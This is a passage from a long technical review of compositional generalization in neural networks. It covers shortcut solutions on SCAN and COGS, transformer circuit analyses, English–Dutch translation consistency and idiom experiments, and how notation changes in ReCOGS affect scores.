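The pointer program is simple but systematic. A network can also do fairly well on a compositional split without following any consistent rule, as Dessì and Baroni (2019) found in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*. They trained an unmodified convolutional network from a translation toolkit on SCAN. The best of about 2,500 combinations of settings scored 69.2% on the "jump" split, far above the recurrent networks, and a combination that did well across several splits scored 60.7% on the same split.

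Dessì and Baroni counted the network's errors for each command word and found about the same error rate for all of them. The score of 69% therefore didn't come from learning some of SCAN's rules and missing others, such as learning "twice" but not "thrice". The network would get a command right and then fail when one verb replaced another that behaves identically in SCAN. For example, it carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run".

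The kinds of errors the network made also depended on its design. When the decoder had access to only a narrow window of its output, it tended to leave out part of a sequence, such as the last of the four turns in "jump around right". With a wider window, it more often substituted one action for another, such as a left turn for a right turn. A network that had learned the rules should make neither mistake.

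Dessì and Baroni conclude that the line between statistical pattern matching and symbolic composition may be less sharp than participants in the debate assume. Baroni later connected this result with an experiment by Andreas, in which one network described objects to another in a code they developed together. Some codes with little compositional structure worked as well for new objects as more compositional ones. A network can therefore handle many new cases without composing, and a test that counts only correct answers will score those cases as successes.

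### Shortcuts in transformers

All of these experiments used networks that transformers have since replaced in most language work. Since 2025, several groups have looked for shortcuts in transformers, either by examining their internal workings or by designing tests where a shortcut and a compositional method give different answers.

*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) showed that COGS, like SCAN, has a flat solution, although COGS seems harder to solve by simple means because its phrases can nest inside one another without a fixed limit. Bruns used a variant of COGS with the same sentences but slightly different logical forms, and wrote a program for it in a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program compares each sentence with 19 fixed patterns, such as a noun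 phrase followed by a verb and another noun phrase. When finding the participants in an event, it skips any noun that comes after a preposition. It never builds a tree of phrases, yet it scored 100% on 20 of the 21 kinds of generalization, including deep nesting, and 92.2% on the remaining one, in which phrases like "on the plate" modify subjects. Bruns did supply a dictionary of word types, which handles much of the lexical generalization in advance.

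The program also helped to explain what trained transformers get wrong. Without its rule about prepositions, it would take the noun nearest to the verb as the agent, so in "The girl on the boat ate the cake" it would choose the boat. This nearest-noun rule causes no errors in training, where prepositional phrases modify only objects. Bruns examined ten transformers, which averaged about 20% on this kind of sentence. In 765 cases the only mistake was the choice of agent, and in 740 of them (about 97%) the network had chosen the nearest noun. This is unusually precise evidence of a particular shortcut, but it covers only sentences with one verb and one mistake, and answers with several mistakes are common.

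Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers to translate generated English sentences into Japanese. In the training data, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects ("gave the pen on the table to Liam"), while in the test sentences they modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat"). The whole network got 47.0% of the test sentences right. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a part of the network that works better when the rest is switched off, and found such a subnetwork that scored 91.4%.

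To find out how the subnetwork reached 91.4% accuracy, Kumon and Yanaka erased selected grammatical information from its internal representations. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they erased everything about where phrases begin and end, so the subnetwork did depend on grammar. Accuracy fell much less when they erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, which a compositional solution would need for every test sentence. Some of the subnetwork's accuracy must therefore have come from a non-compositional method. They found that the network acquired this method early in training and kept it, while the part that relied on grammar developed more slowly.

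The figure of 91.4% calls for caution because some of the test-type sentences were used to find the subnetwork. It shows what the trained network contains, not how it would normally perform. The erasure results are also limited, because they show that the other method does not use the erased information but not what that method is.

### New combinations of old functions

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, November 2026) described a shortcut that comes from the way researchers split their data. The networks had to apply a series of functions to six-letter strings, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or returning the most frequent letter. Different series can do the same thing. For "banana", taking the most frequent letter and then keeping the vowels gives "a", and so does keeping the vowels first. If one order is in the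 training data and the other is in the test, the test series looks new, but the network can reuse an answer it learned to produce in training.

Pruthi and colleagues first used six random one-to-one lookup tables as the functions, so that no two series in their tests were equivalent. Transformers trained only on final answers scored exactly 0% on new series, even those of just two functions. When the researchers added a function that does nothing, the same kind of network scored almost perfectly. A random split could now put "A, nothing, B" in training and "A, B, nothing" in the test, and these two series have the same effect.

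With the ordinary string functions, Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test series had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 4% when none did and 70% when all did. These figures use a broad definition, under which two series are equivalent if they agree on at least 1% of inputs. Under stricter definitions, test series with no equivalent in training can still partly match training series. Accuracy without shared equivalents was 28% when equivalence required agreement on half the inputs and 84% when it required agreement on 95%. This is roughly what one would expect if the networks reuse the most similar function they have learned, which gives the right answer whenever the two functions agree.

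Transformers that Pruthi and colleagues trained to write out each intermediate result did far better. They were nearly perfect on new series of the trained length, even with the lookup tables, but became unreliable when the length changed or when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions. The near-total failure is therefore specific to networks that have to give the final answer in one go. SCAN and COGS also require answers without intermediate results, though their output sequences partly mirror the steps.

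Reusing known functions is close to what Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, call pattern matching: swapping one piece of an input for another that has led to the same results in the same contexts. Suppose that in a network's training data, pieces A and B give the same answer when followed by C and again when followed by D. If the data also includes A followed by E, the network can use that answer for B followed by E, even if it has learned nothing about why A and B are alike.

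With this definition, they could calculate in advance which new inputs a network could reach by such swaps. On a task with 50 symbols and two random functions applied in turn, transformers stayed at chance level (about 2%) on inputs that swaps could not reach, however long the training lasted. On reachable inputs, accuracy rose with the number of contexts in which the network had seen two pieces behave alike. Chang and colleagues also found that the network's internal representations of inputs with the same intermediate result formed tight clusters. Swapping of this kind is more than memorization, and it ought to work for words like "jump" and "walk". But the "jump" split gives a network almost no shared contexts from which to learn that the two words are alike.

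### Shortcuts that fail on longer problems

A shortcut can work perfectly on problems of one length and fail on slightly longer ones. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) gave transformers chains of statements in shuffled order, where each statement keeps or flips the value from the one before it in the chain. They compared BERT, in which every layer has its own weights, with ALBERT, a version that repeats the same layer. Both learned to solve chains of four perfectly. On the fifth and sixth values, BERT was right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, while ALBERT could continue the chain.

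The number of layers each model needed gives a hint about its method. BERT could solve chains of four with only two layers, too few to follow one link per layer. ALBERT needed at least four layers, as a network would if it worked through one link at a time. Redman and colleagues hypothesize, with supporting evidence, that ALBERT's solution is similar to a loop in a computer program.

BERT's shortcut also made later learning harder. BERT and ALBERT both failed when Redman and colleagues gave them problems that combined several tasks they had learned separately. Gradually mixing the tasks during training fixed this for ALBERT but not for BERT, whose shortcut seems to have become entrenched.

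### How the training data affects the solution

Whether a transformer finds a general solution also depends on its training examples. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that on SCAN's "jump" split, plain two-layer transformers memorized instead of reaching a compositional solution under every weight decay schedule the researchers tried. Weight decay is a standard technique that discourages large weights and often reduces memorization.

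In Moisio and colleagues' variants of SCAN, transformers scored between 0% and 3% on longer "jump" commands when the training data had only the three other ordinary verbs. Adding 90 invented verbs that behave in the same way raised the score to as much as 93%, with roughly the same amount of training data. A network can learn separately how each of three verbs behaves, but when there are more than 90 verbs and fewer examples of each, it is probably easier to learn what they have in common.

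The same thing happened with phrases in COGS. As Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, such as "a small mouse that walked", the network's accuracy on subjects with a prepositional phrase rose from 1.7% to 92.4%, even though it never saw such a subject in training. A low score on the original dataset can therefore reflect how little variety the dataset contains, and the same architecture may be able to score much higher.

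### A network that does compose

None of this shows that every high-scoring network uses a shortcut. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced how a small transformer solved a task much like the one with invented words and colored circles. Each problem defined some symbols as colors and showed what a function did to two of them. The network then had to apply the same function to other symbols. It got 98% of 2,000 new problems right.

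Suppose that A is red, B is blue, C is green and D is pink, and that the example for the function S is "A S D = pink red", so S swaps its two symbols. The question is "B S C". Tang and colleagues found that the network works as follows:

1. It marks B as the first symbol in the question and C as the last, and passes these marks on to blue and green.
2. In the example, it traces pink back to the last symbol and red back to the first. This gives it the function's pattern: last, then first.
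3. It reads along that pattern. For "last" it finds the color with the matching mark, green, and for "first" it finds blue.

The answer is green blue. This procedure doesn't depend on the particular colors or symbols, and the network works out the function's pattern from the example. Tang and colleagues confirmed the account by disabling individual parts of the network, which disrupted the steps those parts were supposed to carry out, and by editing its internal signals, which changed its answers in predictable ways. Each question contained only one function, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could apply one function to the result of another.

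The third step moves a pointer along a sequence, much like the pointer in the criticism of SCAN. Here the pointer is part of a method that assigns values to symbols and applies a rule to them, so finding a pointer in a network doesn't prove that the network avoids composition.

A network can therefore get a perfect score on an artificial test through composition, a shortcut, or a mixture of both like the one Kumon and Yanaka found. To tell these apart, researchers have to trace the network's method or use a test on which the shortcut would give a different answer. NACS is such a test for decoders that can't see their own output, and the lookup tables are one for networks that reuse familiar functions. Each of these tests rules out only the shortcut its designers had in mind.

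## The case that natural language needs a different kind of compositionality

Another criticism of artificial tests is that learning every rule of SCAN, even without shortcuts, would be weak evidence that a network could handle English, because English doesn't follow rules of that kind. In SCAN, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP wherever it appears, but the meaning of many English phrases depends on their context.

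### Local and global compositionality

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, compare artificial tests to arithmetic. The value of (3 + 5) is 8 in every calculation, so one can work out a long expression one bracket at a time, starting with the innermost. This is local compositionality, in which the meaning of a phrase depends only on its immediate parts. Under global compositionality, a phrase's meaning may also depend on the rest of the sentence or the context.

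Their examples show why English needs the global kind:

- In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the dates are probably fruit. Nothing in "she liked dates" settles this, so a translator into a language with different words for the fruit and the appointment has to look at the bananas.
- "Kicked the bucket" often means "died", but not in "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement".
- "Raining cats and dogs" means raining heavily. Translated word for word into Dutch, it becomes "het regent katten en honden", which is nonsense.

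The paradox in the title is that local processing makes generalization reliable, yet much of language cannot be interpreted locally. Someone who can interpret "the girl" on its own can interpret it in any new sentence, provided that the rest of the sentence doesn't affect its meaning. Global compositionality allows for words like "date" and "bucket", whose meanings can depend on the rest of the sentence, but it gives up that guarantee. If a reader needs the whole sentence to interpret each part, knowing the parts helps much less with a new sentence.

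(The terms vary between fields. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "global" is narrower and means that the parts of an expression's parts can matter too. On that view, "book thieves steal" and "biblioklepts steal" could differ in meaning even if "biblioklept" is a synonym of "book thief", because only one of the two subjects has parts of its own.)

Many semanticists would deny that such examples refute even strict compositionality. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality II*, point out that the principle applies to expressions with one meaning each, and "kick the bucket" has two. One could treat the idiom as a single long word, or say that a different grammatical rule forms it, and then compose the rest of the sentence as usual. They add that idioms probably need different treatments, since "strings were pulled" keeps its figurative meaning but "the bucket was kicked" loses it.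 The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar approach to ambiguous words. "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam" has one representation with a bird and another with a machine, both well formed, and readers use their knowledge of the world to choose between them.

These replies seem right as a defense of the principle, but they do little to justify the tests. They assume that someone has already picked the right reading, but a translation system gets only the text and has to decide whether "the bucket" is literal or part of an idiom before it can compose anything. SCAN has no ambiguous words or idioms, so it doesn't test whether a system can make this decision.

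The other half of the paradox is also open to question. Pagin and Westerståhl argue that people's ability to understand new sentences shows only that meanings must be computable, a weaker requirement than compositionality. They see a better argument for compositionality in speed, because people interpret speech almost as fast as they hear it, and suitably simple compositional rules would keep the number of steps small. That makes local processing a good default, but not necessary for generalization.

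### A different puzzle about translation

This paradox differs from the similar puzzle of why networks fail SCAN's compositional splits yet translate well. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, call that puzzle a "perplexing situation" because many researchers regard compositional generalization as a core requirement for understanding language.

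Baroni cites an experiment by Gulordava and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia text and tested whether it preferred the grammatical verb in nonsense sentences. For example, it had to choose between "understand" and "understands" to complete "I realize the wars on which I should revise your hunt". In Italian, the network chose correctly 85.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% for people. The network can't have memorized such sentences, so networks of roughly the kind that fail SCAN can learn fairly abstract grammar.

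The paradox that Dankers and colleagues describe is about language itself and would exist without neural networks. The puzzle about translation is why networks that translate well do poorly on SCAN. The two could be related, because translation may not need processing to be as strictly local as SCAN does. Large training sets may also make up for the networks' lack of systematicity in translation, as Lake and Baroni suggested.

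### The English–Dutch experiments

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, who had all worked on the five tests described earlier, adapted three of them from an artificial string-editing task to translation. They trained transformers on real English–Dutch translations, using all 69 million sentence pairs, one eighth of them (about 8.6 million) or about 1 million. For each training-set size, they trained five models from different random starting points. The average BLEU scores on an ordinary translation test were 25.8, 24.4 and 20.6, from the largest training set to the smallest.

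Translation accuracy is hard to use as a measure because a sentence usually has several good translations. Dankers and colleagues instead measured consistency, by changing one part of a sentence and checking whether the translation of the rest stayed the same.

They used three kinds of test sentence. Template sentences were short and simple, such as "The poet criticises the king". Semi-natural sentences put longer phrases from the training corpus into templates, as in a sentence about someone reading "an article about the development of ascites in rats with liver cirrhosis". Natural sentences came straight from the corpus.

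The first test measured systematicity in two ways. In the noun-swap version, the researchers replaced one noun with another and counted the two translations as consistent if they differed in only one word, ignoring any change between the Dutch articles "de" and "het". In the conjunction version, they joined two sentences with "and", changed either one noun in the first sentence or the whole sentence, and compared the translations of the second. The table shows how often the translations were consistent.

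| Change | Test sentences | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million pairs | 69 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the subject | Template | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| Noun in the subject | Semi-natural | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| Noun after the verb | Template | 76% | 87% | 88% |
| One noun in the first sentence | Template | 81% | 90% | 92% |
| One noun in the first sentence | Semi-natural | 65% | 73% | 76% |
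| One noun in the first sentence | Natural | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Whole first sentence | Template | 53% | 76% | 82% |
| Whole first sentence | Semi-natural | 29% | 49% | 49% |
| Whole first sentence | Natural | 25% | 39% | 47% |

Changing an unrelated word often changed the rest of the translation. In "The aunts criticise the king, and the man definitely observes the mayor", replacing "king" with "father" moved the word for "definitely" in the other half of the Dutch sentence. When the researchers replaced the whole first sentence, even the models with the most training data changed their translation of a natural second sentence more than half the time.

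Some of the difference between template and natural sentences may come from length, because a translation counts as inconsistent if even one word changes, and longer translations have more words that could change. The template sentences average about 9 words, compared with 16 in the corpus. If each word independently had a 98% chance of staying the same, 83% of 9-word translations would be unchanged but only 72% of 16-word ones. But length can't explain the differences within a row, or why replacing a whole sentence lowered consistency more than replacing a noun.

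More training data made the models more consistent in every row except the noun swap in semi-natural sentences. Dankers and colleagues find this trend somewhat contradictory, because compositionality is supposed to help a learner generalize from *few* examples. They also note that models trained on more data should better capture the natural variety of language, which should make their translations vary more.

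### Synonyms

The second test replaced words with synonyms, which are central to the principle of compositionality. Pagin and Westerståhl show that a language without synonyms would be trivially compositional, so the principle has consequences only where two expressions mean the same thing.

Dankers and colleagues used 20 pairs of British and American terms that usually have the same Dutch translation. Some pairs differ only in spelling, such as "doughnut" and "donut", while others are different words, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant". The figures in each cell are for models trained on 1 million, 8.6 million and 69 million sentence pairs.

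| Test sentences | Whole translation unchanged | Translation of the synonym unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 49% / 67% / 76% | 67% / 82% / 93% |
| Semi-natural | 34% / 55% / 62% | 62% / 84% / 93% |
| Natural | 37% / 52% / 63% | 61% / 75% / 85% |

With enough data, the models usually translated two synonyms the same way, but swapping one for the other could still change the rest of the translation. The clearest case is "aeroplane" and "airplane". In template sentences, the models almost always gave both words the same translation, yet the whole Dutch sentence stayed the same only 54% of the time, averaged over the three training sizes.

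The models did worst on rare words. "Flautist" and "flutist" each occur only about 100 times in the 69 million pairs, and swapping them in natural sentences left the whole translation unchanged 9% of the time. In a sentence about a king who eats a doughnut, changing the spelling to "donut" occasionally led the models to translate the word as "ezel", Dutch for "donkey". The models also sometimes wrongly translated "eggplant" compositionally, as "egg" plus "plant".

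### Idioms during training

For the third test, the researchers chose 20 English idioms that occur at least 200 times in the corpus and that the human translators had rarely translated literally. They searched the output for words that suggest a literal translation. The Dutch for "by heart" is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"), so a translation containing "hart" ("heart") is probably too literal. They repeated the check at ten points during training.

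Very early in training, the models produced little except common Dutch words. They then translated the idioms literally, and memorized the correct translations only later. In the models trained on the most data, the share of literal translations in natural sentences peaked at 90% for "by heart" and 95% for "out of the blue", but only 11% for "come to terms with". At the end of training, models trained on less data still translated idioms literally more often than those trained on the most data.

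The models translated idioms literally more often in template and semi-natural sentences than in natural ones. When the researchers surrounded the idioms with random words, nearly all the translations were literal, including those of "out of the blue", which the fully trained models rarely got wrong in proper sentences. The models had evidently learned to translate it figuratively in certain contexts, rather than storing it as one long word, as a semanticist might.

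Across the three tests, the models made opposite errors. They let unrelated words affect a translation when they should have worked locally, and they worked too locally on idioms. Dankers and colleagues conclude that the models can do both kinds of processing but don't always use the right one.

### Harmless and harmful changes

An inconsistent translation can still be a good one, so the researchers inspected by hand 900 inconsistent pairs from each of the first two tests. In the systematicity test, 40% of the changes involved an error in one of the two translations. Another 38% were rephrasings in which both versions were equally good or bad, 16% came from ambiguity in the English, and 6% were differences in formatting, mostly punctuation.

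In one error, the model translated "poets" correctly in one sentence but as "de potten" ("the pots") in the other. Many of the ambiguities came from the test design. In "The friend wishes that the lawyers scream, and the victims...", the clause about the victims can be a separate statement or a second thing that the friend wishes. Dutch word order differs between the two readings, and the models switched readings when "directors" replaced "lawyers". The joined sentences were often strange enough that a human translator might hesitate over them.

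Errors made up 59% of the changes with the smallest training set, falling to 34% and then 27% with more data. Combined with the average inconsistency in the conjunction test, this suggests that harmful changes affected 28% of sentence pairs with the least data and 8% with the most, though these figures are very rough because a pair can contain several changes. That is a much larger improvement than the consistency scores alone show, and it fits the idea that data can make up for a lack of systematicity.

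Dankers and colleagues discuss the main difficulty with their method. Compositionality relates expressions to meanings, and they use translations as a stand-in for meanings, but one sentence can have many correct translations. If a model translates "athlete" as "atleet" in one sentence and "sporter" in another, its behavior isn't strictly local, but it is hard to say it made a mistake. They argue that such changes can still matter where people need predictable output, and they found no sign of good reasons for the changes. For example, a switch from British to American spelling didn't lead to a matching change of style in the Dutch.

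Consistency scores also miss errors that both translations share. A model that translated every idiom word for word would be perfectly consistent. The scores are better read as a measure of how far a change spreads than of translation quality.

The study shows that artificial tests leave out part of the ability that language requires, namely deciding when to compose locally and when to use the wider context. It can't show that models trained on artificial data fail on real text, because all of its models learned from natural text. Defenders of artificial tests can also cite its results. The template sentences are simple enough to translate locally, and the models still made unnecessary changes, some of them plainly wrong, so testing for local composition is worthwhile even if it is not enough.

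### Idioms in seven languages

The 20 idioms were common ones, and rarer idioms are much harder. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) used existing transformers to translate about 37,000 English sentences, containing 1,482 expressions that can be idioms, into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish. The models distinguished figurative from literal uses only slightly, translating the expression word for word in 76–82% of figurative cases and 91–95% of literal ones, depending on the language.

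The researchers counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of at least one key word in the idiom. Speakers of the seven languages checked a sample and agreed with 74–97% of the word-for-word labels on figurative examples. A word-for-word translation can be correct if the other language has the same idiom, and a paraphrase can be wrong, so the percentages of word-for-word translations are not error rates.

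Dankers, Lucas and Titov also looked at what happened inside the networks when they did paraphrase an idiom. The encoder's attention was stronger among the idiom's words and weaker between those words and the rest of the sentence, as if it were treating the idiom as a unit. The decoder then drew less on the English noun. To test whether these signals mattered, the researchers erased the information that separated idioms the network would paraphrase from those it would translate literally. Between 27% and 40% of the paraphrases turned into word-for-word translations. But erasing information about how common the words were had nearly the same effect (27–34%), so the experiment mostly shows that idiomatic translations are fragile and give way to word-for-word ones when the network is disturbed.

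They conclude by warning that attempts to make translation models more compositional, including the work of Chaabouni and colleagues, could help with new combinations but worsen the translation of idioms. They recommend checking for this, which is sensible, though their experiments did not test whether any of these methods harms idioms.

### Measuring how compositional an example is

If some sentences can be read locally and others can't, it would be useful to know which are which. Compound divergence doesn't help with this because it describes a whole split and measures how new its combinations are, not whether their meanings follow from their parts.

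In *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, Dankers and Titov (2023) proposed a compositionality score for individual examples. They used a network that follows a sentence's grammatical tree, combining two neighboring parts at a time and passing the result upward. Such a network can still avoid local composition by passing up details of every word and interpreting them only at the end. The researchers therefore trained a second version with a bottleneck, which limits how much information each part can pass on, and compared the two networks' internal representations of the same example. If a phrase can be interpreted locally, the bottleneck should make little difference, because only the result has to be passed on. If the interpretation of an early word depends on a later one, the bottleneck removes information that the network will need.

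They first tried this on arithmetic with planted exceptions. In 12% of the training examples, a zero in the right half of an expression took the value of the first number in the whole expression. In (2 + 3) − (0 + 4), for example, the zero counts as 2, so the answer is −1 instead of 1. The ordinary network learned to handle the exceptions fairly well, even though it worked through the tree in the usual way. The bottleneck hurt the exceptions much more than the regular examples, and ranking the examples by the difference between the two networks largely separated the exceptions from the rest.

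Next they ranked sentences from film reviews by how compositional they were, where the task was to judge how positive or negative each sentence was. Nobody knows the correct ranking, but the results look plausible. Sentences with sarcasm, idioms or mixed feelings tended to rank lower, while sentences whose parts all had the same sentiment ranked higher.

The ranking also partly predicted difficulty. A recurrent network got 50.5% right when the test set contained the most compositional sentences and 39.4% when it contained the least compositional ones. The gap was much smaller for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, which scored 54.6% and 51.6%. RoBERTa did best on a random split (56.5%), so part of its difficulty on the other two splits may have come simply from training and test data differing systematically. When training data was scarce, both models learned more from the compositional sentences.

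The method needs a grammatical tree for each sentence, and a poor tree can make an ordinary sentence look non-compositional. It also defines compositionality in the strict local sense. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that this definition practically equates language with arithmetic.

### Idioms and consistency in current language models

Large language models have made idiom translation much better. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) attributes this to their size and the huge amounts of text they are trained on, which give them more chances to memorize what idioms mean. The English–Dutch models also learned idioms by memorizing their meanings.

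The improvement has not removed the problem. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) examined 900 translations, by nine systems, of text from news, Wikipedia, social media and other websites. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. The errors included literal translations, partial translations and omitted idioms. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so today's best models may well do better. But *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), a study of the Arabic spoken in Morocco, also reports that an otherwise strong model was occasionally too literal.

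Automatic scoring can hide such errors. *The Lay of the Land* tested systems that score translations without comparing them to a human reference. Most of these systems, especially older and smaller ones, rated literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones. Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between existing automatic scores and human ratings of idioms was below 0.48. A developer who relied on these scores could make a translation system more literal while believing it had improved.

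Recent models look much more consistent when only the meaning has to stay the same. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) gives GPT-4o-mini a score of 98.0 on translation, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. This measure allows for different wording, so a switch from "atleet" to "sporter" should lower the score only slightly. That avoids the main difficulty in the English–Dutch study, but it also means the two sets of figures can't be compared.

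Another way around the difficulty is to translate into logic, where it is much clearer whether two outputs mean the same thing. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) had GPT-4 turn reasoning problems into logical formulas, then reworded the problems without changing their meaning. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, and changing the grammar, for example from active to passive, lowered it by about 11. Unlike the differences in the Dutch outputs, these failures can't be explained as rephrasings, because the answers became wrong.

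Similar instability appears outside translation. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words with synonyms shifted Mistral-Large's score on one benchmark by 9.4 points from 80.0, while changing sentence structure shifted it by only 2.0. A language model chose the synonyms, so a few may have altered the meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often answered a question correctly but failed when it was reworded. In many other cases, models failed the original question but answered the reworded one correctly, so they contained the necessary information but could not use it reliably.

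## The case that scores reflect format, vocabulary and training details

On an artificial test, the notation a model must answer in can matter as much as the wording of the question. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that notation explains the worst results on COGS, a dataset of generated English sentences and their logical forms. Other researchers have found equally large effects from the training procedure, the number of words in a dataset and the text a model was pretrained on.

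### One sentence in two notations

COGS is meant to test whether a model can work out what sentences mean. Because meanings can't be observed directly, Kim and Linzen scored logical forms, and a model has to reproduce the reference string exactly. Wu and colleagues point out that many other strings would express the same meaning. The table shows the logical form of "A zebra needed to walk" in COGS and in ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues' revised version.

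| Part of the meaning | COGS | ReCOGS |
|---|---|---|
| There is a zebra | `zebra(x_1)` | `zebra(47)` |
| The zebra does the needing | `need.agent(x_2, x_1)` | `need(13)`, `agent(13, 47)` |
| What it needs is the walking | `need.xcomp(x_2, x_4)` | `xcomp(13, 48)` |
| The same zebra does the walking | `walk.agent(x_4, x_1)` | `walk(48)`, `agent(48, 47)` |

Because COGS numbers its variables by word position, the zebra has to be x_1. In logic the numbers are only labels, so changing every x_1 to x_7 would keep the meaning, but the answer would be wrong under exact match. ReCOGS uses random numbers, and its scoring accepts any consistent renaming and any order of the terms. If the reference is `table(46) AND sturdy(46)`, then `table(1) AND sturdy(1)` is also correct, but `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` is wrong because `sturdy` no longer applies to the table.

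### Changing one detail at a time

Before building ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues altered COGS in small steps. They trained a transformer and an LSTM from scratch 20 times each on every version.

The smallest change was to delete symbols that carry no information. A COGS model writes the variable x_3 as three symbols, "x", "_" and "3", and the first two never vary. Deleting these two raised the transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences like "James rolled Paula", where "Paula" appears in training only as a one-word example. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 91.9% on sentences whose object is a name that appears in training only as a subject.

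The likely reason is that a network that has just written a comma is strongly biased toward writing "x" next, even when the right answer is a name. In the training data, a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. After the deletion, however, the LSTM's score on the "Paula" sentences fell slightly, from 21.9% to 18.1%, and scores on the structural splits hardly changed.

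Those splits needed other changes. In the splits with deeply nested clauses and phrases, deeper nesting also means longer sentences, and longer sentences need higher variable numbers. If 47 is the highest number in the training data, a network that needs 48 in the test has never learned to produce it. To separate length from depth, Wu and colleagues joined training examples end to end, renumbered the variables and added up to 3,072 of these longer examples to the training set. None had deeper nesting than the original examples. Both networks improved greatly and far exceeded the best earlier results that Wu and colleagues list, 25% on nested clauses and 35% on nested prepositional phrases.

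A defender of COGS could reply that handling greater length is part of productivity, and Wu and colleagues accept that the original failure shows a real limitation of these networks. But the scores near zero had looked like an inability to interpret nested clauses, and the networks turned out to be able to interpret them.

### Modified subjects

In the hardest split, prepositional phrases move from objects to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". In training, the term that links the cake to the table always contains fairly high-numbered variables and never comes first after the semicolon. In the test, this term contains x_1 and has to come first, but none of the trained networks' answers put such a term there.

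Wu and colleagues loosened these patterns without changing any meanings. In 5% of the training examples with prepositional phrases, they moved the object to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold", and they scattered the filler word "um" through another 5%. The transformer's accuracy rose from zero to 20.5% and the LSTM's to 8.7%. In a separate version, they added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects. The transformer then reached 24.7% and the LSTM 54.9%.

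Moisio and colleagues dispute the explanation for that last gain. If numbering and word order were the obstacle, the "painting" phrases ought to help most in subjects, where the test needs them. But when they put the phrases only in subjects, a transformer scored 0.2%, compared with 32.0% with the phrases in both positions (though individual training runs varied a lot). They attribute the gain, like those in their other experiments, to more kinds of noun phrase appearing in the same places. This is a good objection to one of the three modifications, but it doesn't explain the gains from "um" and from reordering, which add no new kind of phrase. Moisio and colleagues agree that surface details have some effect.

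Wu and colleagues also ask whether this split is fair. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner who has seen "on the table" only in objects could reasonably conclude that it belongs only there. Kim and Smolensky tested this with adult native English speakers learning artificial languages. The participants tended to produce modifiers in positions where they had never seen any, even when their knowledge of English worked against doing so. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the same of a model that is supposed to generalize like a person, although these adults, unlike the networks, already knew a language.

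### The ReCOGS scores

ReCOGS combines the shorter variables, the joined examples, the reordered sentences and the filler words. Each original example also appears five times with different random numbers, which helps expand the training set from 24,155 to 135,547 examples.

The resulting benchmark is harder than COGS overall, but both the LSTM and the transformer score above zero on every split. Both score close to 100% on ordinary test sentences. On modified subjects, the LSTM averages 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%, so removing the artifacts revealed some ability but not much.

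Wu and colleagues also made a version of ReCOGS that keeps the word-position numbers, and Bruns later wrote the program with 19 sentence patterns for this version. Both networks did significantly better on it than on ReCOGS itself. The arbitrary numbering in COGS made deep nesting almost impossible for the networks, but it evidently also made other sentences too easy, because a network can copy a word's position instead of keeping track of which label belongs to which participant.

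### A notation that loses meaning

Qiu and colleagues proposed a more drastic change in 2022, a version of COGS without variables. "A girl in a house sneezed" becomes `sneeze(agent = girl(nmod.in = house))`, with the terms nested much as the phrases are. Scores are far higher in this notation. On modified subjects, the pretrained model T5 gets 0% in the original notation, according to results collected by Wu and colleagues, and 88.2% without variables, according to *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (Yao and Koller, 2024). The training setups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of that size is hard to attribute to anything except the notation.

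This notation can't show when two mentions refer to the same individual. "A zebra needs to walk" becomes `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`, which Wu and colleagues read as "a zebra needs a zebra to walk". If one zebra in a herd needs another one to walk, but no zebra itself needs to walk, the formula is true and the original sentence is false. The notation has the same problem with "A zebra saw itself". Logicians have known since the 1950s that other notations without variables can avoid this problem, so it comes from this particular design.

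Wu and colleagues rightly call the high scores partly illusory. A model that never has to link two mentions of a zebra skips one of the harder parts of interpretation. But the sentence about the girl mentions each participant once and loses no meaning when translated into the notation, so lost meaning probably explains little of the rise in scores on sentences with modified subjects. The notation seems to help there mostly by removing the numbers.

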